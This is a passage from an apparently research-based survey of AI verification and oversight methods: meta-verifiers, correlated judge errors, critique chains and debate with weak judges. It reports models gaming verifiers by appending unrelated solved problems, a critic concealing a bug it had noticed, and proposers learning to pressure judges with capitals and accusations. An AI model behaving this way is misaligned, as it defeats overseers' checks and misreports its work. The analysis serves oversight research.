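3. If at least $k$ of the critiques that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
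4. If no critique turns out to be valid, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure completely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give a figure for the agreement or the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$.

Some invented numbers show why it could work. Suppose one critique finds a real flaw 30% of the time, and one check of a critique is right 80% of the time. If all attempts are independent, the chance that 16 critiques all miss the flaw and the chance that a majority of five checks is right are

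$$0.7^{16} \approx 0.003 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8^5 + 5\,(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10\,(0.8^3)(0.2^2) \approx 0.94.$$

So an unreliable critic and a fairly reliable checker could together produce good labels. Now suppose also that a critique of a correct proof invents a flaw 20% of the time, and that $k = 2$. If every critique that reports a flaw gives the same score, the procedure sorts proofs like this:

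| | Labeled flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labeled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof | 96% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Correct proof | 1% | 16% | 83% |

The threshold matters because each of the 16 critiques could report a nonexistent flaw that the checks wrongly confirm. With $k = 1$, the procedure would label 17% of correct proofs as flawed.

### When the attempts share their errors

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. The 30% could be an average of flaws that the verifier finds 60% of the time and flaws that it never finds. If the flawed proofs are split evenly between the two kinds, 16 critiques would miss the flaw in half of them, and adding more critiques wouldn't help. Half of the flawed proofs would then get a perfect score, instead of one in 200, and the next verifier would learn to treat such proofs as correct, which is one way errors can accumulate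 from level to level.

A majority vote over several checks of a critique also can't correct errors that the meta-verifier makes every time. If the meta-verifier is always right about 80% of critiques and always wrong about the other 20%, a majority of five checks is right 80% of the time, the same as a single check.

Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, but repeated sampling stops helping fairly soon. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked one model up to 64 times whether a solution was valid. They set the number of votes needed for rejection so that the method rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the method caught 41% of invalid solutions with 16 votes and 40% with 64. On research-level problems, it caught 36% with either number of votes.

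Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. A standard formula converts $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

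$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.39$, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise this above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make different mistakes. People often disagreed about these questions too, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the 51 shared errors may be defensible readings.

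Better judges may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mixing leading models with weaker open ones gave more independent evidence, though a majority vote of the mixed group was slightly less accurate than a vote of those three (91.5% against 93.3%).

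### Prompts, votes and boxes

A model can check critiques without being trained to do so. Huang and Yang (2025) used only prompts in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. A model writes a solution to an olympiad problem and improves it, then acts as a verifier and writes a bug report. In an optional further step, the model reviews the report and deletes any bugs reported in error. It then revises the solution and repeats the process. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times.

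With each of three models, this pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%. These results are for the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much the review of bug reports contributed. Huang and Yang give no figures for the verifier's accuracy, but they observed that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged gaps that mathematicians would accept. The review step suits that pattern because it can remove false complaints but can't add ones the verifier missed. If the solver rejects a complaint, it can also reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

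*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared adding a second level of critique with repeating the first level more times. A model labelled which steps of mathematical solutions were correct, using several methods. In one, it verified a solution, criticised its own verification and merged the two. In others, it verified the solution 16 times and the researchers took a majority vote, either on the final verdict or on each step. They then trained models on the resulting labels and tested those models on solutions in which experts had marked the first error. The scores below combine accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

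| How the labels were made | Trained to give verdicts only | Trained to give reasons too |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, criticised and merged | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 verifications, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, then criticised and merged | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 verifications, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Criticising a single verification helped, but voting helped more. Adding a critique after the vote made one model slightly better and the other worse. Voting had an advantage in this comparison, because its 16 verifications take much more computing than one verification with a critique. The model writing the critiques also had no special training in criticising verifications, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier had learned from expert ratings.

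Rahman and colleagues also found that agreement makes a poor reward. When they rewarded a model for matching the majority of its own 16 answers, it improved at first, but after 150 training steps its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Models could exploit trained verifiers too. After a failed solution, some learned to add an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the verifier gave full marks for the added problem. The researchers had to add strict rules about solution format to stop this.

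Giving a checker something simpler to check can make it harder to exploit. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to decide whether an image matches its description. If it doesn't, the verifier either explains the error in words or draws a box around it. Another model compares a written explanation with a known correct one. Scoring a box needs only a formula, which divides the area the box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score 1/3.

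Zhang and colleagues write that boxes outperform explanations, but their results show practically no difference in accuracy. One model improved from 0.650 to 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and another improved from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with explanations. Boxes are faster to score, at about 0.02 milliseconds each instead of 20 for an explanation, and because a formula scores them, misleading wording can't affect the result. But a box doesn't show what is wrong. A box around a hand could mean that it has six fingers or that it should be holding a cup.

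They also question multiplying the reward for the verdict by the reward for the explanation. With a product, a verifier that gets the verdict wrong learns nothing about how to locate the error. Training the two skills as separate tasks worked better in their experiments. DeepSeek's reward is also a product, but a verdict off by half a point still leaves half of the reward.

### Whether a named flaw is easier to check

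Shao and colleagues justify their automatic labels by saying that checking the flaws a critique reports is easier than finding flaws from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. They offer this as an observation from their work, not a measured result. The claim is most doubtful for false critiques, which can be hard to refute.

Nie and colleagues tested a method in which one part searches for errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller pieces. A separate validator receives the problem, the full solution and a single alleged error, and classifies the error as false, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The method rejects the solution if enough checks confirm at least one serious error.

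On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 at separating bad cases from good ones when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged named errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because many of the alleged errors may have been easy to dismiss. The method's results on whole solutions are more convincing. When it could reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it caught 58% of invalid ones, compared with 36% for a vote of 16 verdicts. It also did better than voting when both used the same amount of computing. Searching the solution piece by piece probably accounts for part of the gain.

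But when Nie and colleagues required the method to keep every correct Putnam solution, it could no longer reject any incorrect ones, almost certainly because all 16 checks upheld a false objection to at least one correct solution. A majority of five would have made the same mistake. After the researchers trained the validator on examples of serious errors and of false or minor ones, the method caught 86% of the incorrect solutions without rejecting any correct ones. So checking a named flaw seems easier in mathematics, but a model may need training before it can reliably dismiss a false one.

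A critique can also describe a proof accurately but judge it too severely. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, for instance about a conventional omission or a choice of notation. To reject such a critique, a meta-verifier needs information about what mathematicians usually leave out, which can come only from people's judgments.

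### Flaws that no critique names

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the regress ends with experts' scores and repeated sampling. The experts scored some proofs and some critiques. Nobody trained another model to check the meta-verifier, and a majority vote reduces only its random mistakes. In the last two rounds, the labels therefore depended on how well the experts' earlier judgments carried over to new, harder proofs.

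The final results suggest they carried over quite well. Experts assessed the system's best proofs and found that they fully solved five of the six olympiad problems from 2025 and 11 of the 12 Putnam problems from 2024. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own verification attempts. These were contest problems, though, so the experts could judge the proofs themselves.

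A meta-verifier can't detect what a critique leaves out. DeepSeek's instructions tell it to accept a report of no errors as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors". This makes sense while experts are scoring the proofs, because a verifier that misses a fatal flaw predicts the wrong score and earns no reward. But expert scores don't help with flaws that the experts also miss. If an expert gave full marks to a version of the "/safedir" function in which someone could still swap the file before the call to `open`, a verifier that reported no flaw would earn the full reward. Once the labels are automatic, new proofs have no expert score, so a flawed proof gets a 1 if none of the $n$ critiques identifies the flaw.

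Nie and colleagues ran into this limit on a set of proofs that mathematicians had annotated step by step. Their method caught about 85% of the invalid proofs, and training the validator didn't raise that figure, because the search had found no serious error in most of the rest. Their method also found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by leading AI models had missed, in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years. A meta-verifier would have had no reason to object to any review that reported no errors.

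Developers could also ask the second level to look for omissions. Rahman and colleagues told their model to criticise a verification for missed mistakes as well as wrongly flagged steps. But to find a missed mistake, the model has to search the solution itself.

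## Experiments on whether further levels of critique help

DeepSeek stopped at one level above the critic. Developers could go further by having a model criticise the meta-verifier's ratings, or by letting the author of an answer reply to the critique. Each addition takes time and computing, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the final verdict more than the same effort would if used another way.

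### Judging the critique instead of the answer

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested the smallest possible step, from judging answers to judging critiques. They had pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and measured how often their model could pick out the honest one. They compared two methods:

- **Judging the summary.** The model estimates how likely each summary is to contain a flaw and picks the one with the lower estimate.
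- **Judging the critiques.** The model writes several critiques of each summary and estimates how likely each critique is to be valid and helpful. It picks the summary whose best critique scores lower.

The researchers meant this as a simple version of debate, in which an answer counts as good if the best critique of it fails. Judging the critiques worked worse than judging the summaries directly, though it should work better if critiques are easier to judge than answers. Writing more critiques of each summary helped, but the results seemed to level off below those for direct judging.

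One possible reason is that the helpfulness score doesn't measure how serious a flaw is. In the published samples, a critique saying that "principals" should be "principles" scored 0.73. Another critique scored 0.71 for correcting a summary that said a man called Mike was hiding in the woods to urinate, when he was dead. Judging the summaries by these scores would make the one with the spelling mistake slightly worse.

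Saunders and colleagues expected a model trained to rate severity to do better. They also pointed out that the people who labeled these summaries may have made mostly careless mistakes, and that judging critiques could help more on tasks where people share the same bias.

### People judging other people's critiques

Wen and colleagues went up to three levels of critique to test their conjecture that each is easier to judge than the one before. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, and used 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Participants took turns at different levels:

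1. To write an answer, a participant solved the question and explained the solution.
2. To write a critique, a participant compared two people's answers and then answered the question.
3. To write a critique of critiques, a participant read two answers and two critiques of them, and then answered the question.
4. In two of the subjects, participants also wrote a third-level critique, after reading two critiques of critiques and everything below them.

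On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for answers to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% at the level above that. But higher levels also draw on more people's work. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so producing one takes five pieces of work. With the same effort, five people could answer the question and vote, or two could answer it and three could write critiques and vote.

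| Subject | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

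At equal effort, most of the gain from the extra level disappears. Critiques of critiques beat the better of the two votes by 4 points in mathematics, but by at most 1.6 points, or one question, in the other subjects. In English reading the scores were 60.9% and 60.8%, and in Chinese reading they were equal.

The third level, which takes seven pieces of work, did somewhat better. It beat the best vote of the same size by 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 in English reading. Those leads are two or three questions out of 64, so they could easily be due to chance. Still, no vote beat the higher level in any subject.

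Participants did more than count opinions. They scored 90.6% in mathematics, but would have scored 81.3% if they had followed the majority of the two answers and two critiques they saw. They also tended to get faster and more confident at higher levels of critique. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 18 minutes for an answer to 10 minutes for a critique of critiques.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

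The accuracy figures measure how often participants at every level answered the original question correctly, not how often they rated a critique correctly.

The experiment scores participants only on their final answers, so it doesn't measure how well they judge the critiques. Suppose the right answer to a question is B, but both critiques choose C because of the same algebra mistake. A participant who finds the mistake and chooses B gets the same credit as one who skips the critiques and solves the problem from scratch. A participant also gets full marks for accepting the reasoning of a critique that reaches B through two mistakes that cancel out. The reward for DeepSeek's first verifier had the same loophole.

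The results show that people answer questions better after reading other people's attempts, and slightly better still when those attempts build on each other. These results are only indirect evidence that a critique of a critique is easier to judge than a critique. A direct test would use critiques that experts had marked as valid or invalid and ask participants at each level to tell them apart.

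The conditions were also more favorable than those in which people supervise AI. The participants had similar abilities, nobody tried to mislead anyone, and most of them could have solved many of the questions alone.

### People judging AI-written critiques

Wen and colleagues came closer to that setting in another experiment, with harder mathematics questions and an English test for university students. A small (7B) and a large (72B) version of the model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and criticised their own work, and people did only the last step. The table shows how often people chose the right answer.

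| Subject and model | Without AI | After AI answers | After AI critiques | After AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Average | 39% | 62% | 64% | 64% |

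Nearly all the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding its critiques raised the average by about two points, and adding its critiques of critiques did not raise it further. In three of the four settings, people did worse with the critiques of critiques than without them, though only by one to three questions.

The paper instead emphasises that, in 10 of 12 comparisons, people scored higher than the AI outputs they had just read, by up to 8.6 points. This suggests that they could supervise a model that was better at the task than they were. However, people saw two AI outputs each time, and the paper doesn't report what a vote of several outputs would have scored.

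The researchers also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because the method needs outputs that differ. But a model's critiques are most likely to repeat its error on questions it always gets wrong, so the results probably overstate how well self-critique works.

In a further experiment, models also did the last step. One model solved mathematics problems and criticised its own work, and another wrote the final critique. The researchers trained a reward model on those final critiques and measured how well it picked correct solutions. They report that extra levels generally helped when the final critic was smaller than the model it judged, but a direct critique worked better when the critic was larger. Not every version of the paper makes this claim. The researchers also say further tests suggest that current models may not critique well enough, particularly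 at finding critical errors. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

### One critique or a full debate

A rebuttal adds depth in a different way, by letting whoever wrote the answer criticise the critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how much rebuttals add when a weaker model judges a stronger one, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used programming-contest problems and visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, both of which have answers that a program can check.

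A strong model, the proposer, answers the question. A copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. The two then make speeches, and the weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. Unlike in the original theory of debate, the critic can agree, and both sides can win. For comparison, the judge also decides after reading only the proposer's defence of its answer.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for right answers and the F1 score for wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five pairs of models. In the other two it made almost no difference (+1.4 and −0.2). The judges' error rates show where the improvement came from:

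| Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 22% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 24% | 19% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (logic) | 37% | 30% | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 17% | 18% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
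| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 25% | 24% | 23% | 22% | 24% |

In the top three rows, judges who saw a single critique made roughly half as many errors as judges who saw only the answer. They also did better than judges who heard the proposer's defence, mostly because they approved fewer wrong answers, which is the more useful kind of improvement for training.

Rebuttals added almost nothing. In those three pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. The later speeches did make the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more lenient. It switched from rejecting an answer to accepting it 104 times and the other way only 28 times, but its error rate hardly changed.

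The size of the benefit also depends on the judge and its instructions. With simpler instructions, the 14-point gain for Qwen3.5-35B shrank to 7.3 points. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the gain was 3.3 points under the original instructions and 1.9 under the simpler ones. The gains were smaller because the judge's performance without debate improved, while its performance with debate stayed about the same.

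### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to succeed. One is that the critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge does. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate still failed in two. In those two pairs, the critic's own verdicts were no more accurate than the judge's, or only barely.

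The other condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and note whether the judge checked anything itself. In the three successful pairs, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always checked something. With gpt-oss-20B, the share with any checking was 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. This judge seems to have reported the critique instead of doing its own checking.

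Weak judges had looked much more capable in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, where they probably saw few false critiques.

The evidence for the two conditions is limited. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. No person has checked Claude's reading of the transcripts.

In the successful pairs, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so the error rates are also consistent with the judge simply copying the critic's verdict. The transcripts suggest that the judges did more than copy, but a developer who trusted the critic could still have dropped the judge and lost almost no accuracy. The judge matters when the critic might be untrustworthy, and the researchers did not test critics trained to mislead.

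### A counterexample the judge checked

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiment, illustrates success with a programming problem about trees. In a tree, every node except the root hangs from another node. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes at or below it. Given $n$ nodes and a number $s$, the program has to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or print "No" if none exists.

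The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree has $n$ nodes and each of the others has one, so the total is

$$n + (n-1) = 2n - 1.$$

The proposer's program printed "No" for small totals only if $s$ was below $n$. For $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, it printed a star, even though no tree exists because the smallest total is 5.

Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. After the debate, it worked through $n = 3$, $s = 3$, saw that the total came to 5, and rejected the program.

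According to the post, the critic had pointed out the minimum for a star and given a failing case. The full transcript in the paper contradicts this. The critic's official position was that the program was correct, with "No correctness bugs found". In notes before its first speech, the critic worked out the minimum of $2n-1$ and noted that the program might fail, but decided to keep defending it because it had been instructed to present its position as correct. The other participants seem to have seen these notes, since the proposer's next speech plays down the input that the critic had identified as a possible failure. The judge chose a different input, found the bug, and marked both the proposer and the critic wrong.

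So the judge did check, but it had to overrule the critique to reach the right verdict. The case also shows that the rules give a critic a reason to hide a flaw it notices later, because it has to stand by its opening position.

### An objection the judge did not check

The failed example comes from gpt-oss. The proposer's program for another problem came down to this:

```python
m = 1
while m < n:
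    m *= 2
print(4 * m)
```

For $n = 0$, the right answer is 1, but the program prints 4 because the loop never runs and `m` stays at 1. In its last speech, the critic named this input and gave the right answer, though it wrongly said the program would print 0.

The judge responded with a table of test cases. In the row for $n = 0$, it wrote that the program has a special case for zero and prints 1, but the program has no such line. The judge concluded that the critic was wrong and approved the program with 99% confidence.

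The critic supplied a witness here, but a witness settles a dispute only if somebody checks it. Instead of checking it, this judge wrote down what a successful test would look like. For code, developers can avoid this problem by having a computer run the code on the input.

Critics invent test results too. In another case, a critic traced a correct program by hand but left out a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the missing line in its rebuttal, which was a valid critique of the critique, but the critic repeated the same trace.

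In both the tree problem and the $n = 0$ problem, the useful hint came after the critic's opening statement. Later speeches can therefore contain something new, even though they made no difference on average.

### Where the gains come from

The need for a critic with more knowledge than the judge may also explain the other results. In the 2022 test by Saunders and colleagues, one model wrote the critiques and judged both them and the summaries, so the critiques gave it little new information. The participants in the first experiment by Wen and colleagues had similar abilities, and a further level of critique did barely better than a vote. When people read answers from a model that was better at the task than they were, their accuracy rose sharply, but further critiques by the same model added little.

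Rahman and colleagues similarly found that when models labeled the steps of mathematical solutions, repeating the first check and voting helped more than criticising it. If someone can collect only a few more judgments, independent first-level critiques seem more useful than a deeper chain, at least on questions as short as these.

None of these experiments included long arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. A single critique may be enough for a program that fails on one small input, but a dispute over a 10,000-step argument might need many exchanges to reach a step the judge can check.

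### Rebuttals during training

Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to verdicts by existing models. They did not train any model to debate, and they point out that rebuttals could still be useful in training. For instance, a critic that expects a rebuttal may learn not to invent flaws, and a proposer that has to defend its answer may learn to give better ones, even if the rebuttals never change a verdict.

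Google DeepMind's 2026 study of debate training compared training in which the judge saw only the proposer's answer, the answer and a critique, or the answer, a critique and a rebuttal. In one version of the experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. They expected a judge that couldn't solve the problems alone to depend more on the debate, and the extra rounds did help more. Adding a rebuttal improved both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's opening answers, which the researchers consider tentative evidence in favour of longer debates.

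The rebuttals became more aggressive, as the proposer learned to use bold type and capital letters and to accuse the critic. These tactics give the judge no new information about the mathematics, so the benefit may have come mainly from the effect on earlier turns. They also suggest that the proposer was learning to pressure the judge, which could become a problem with longer training.
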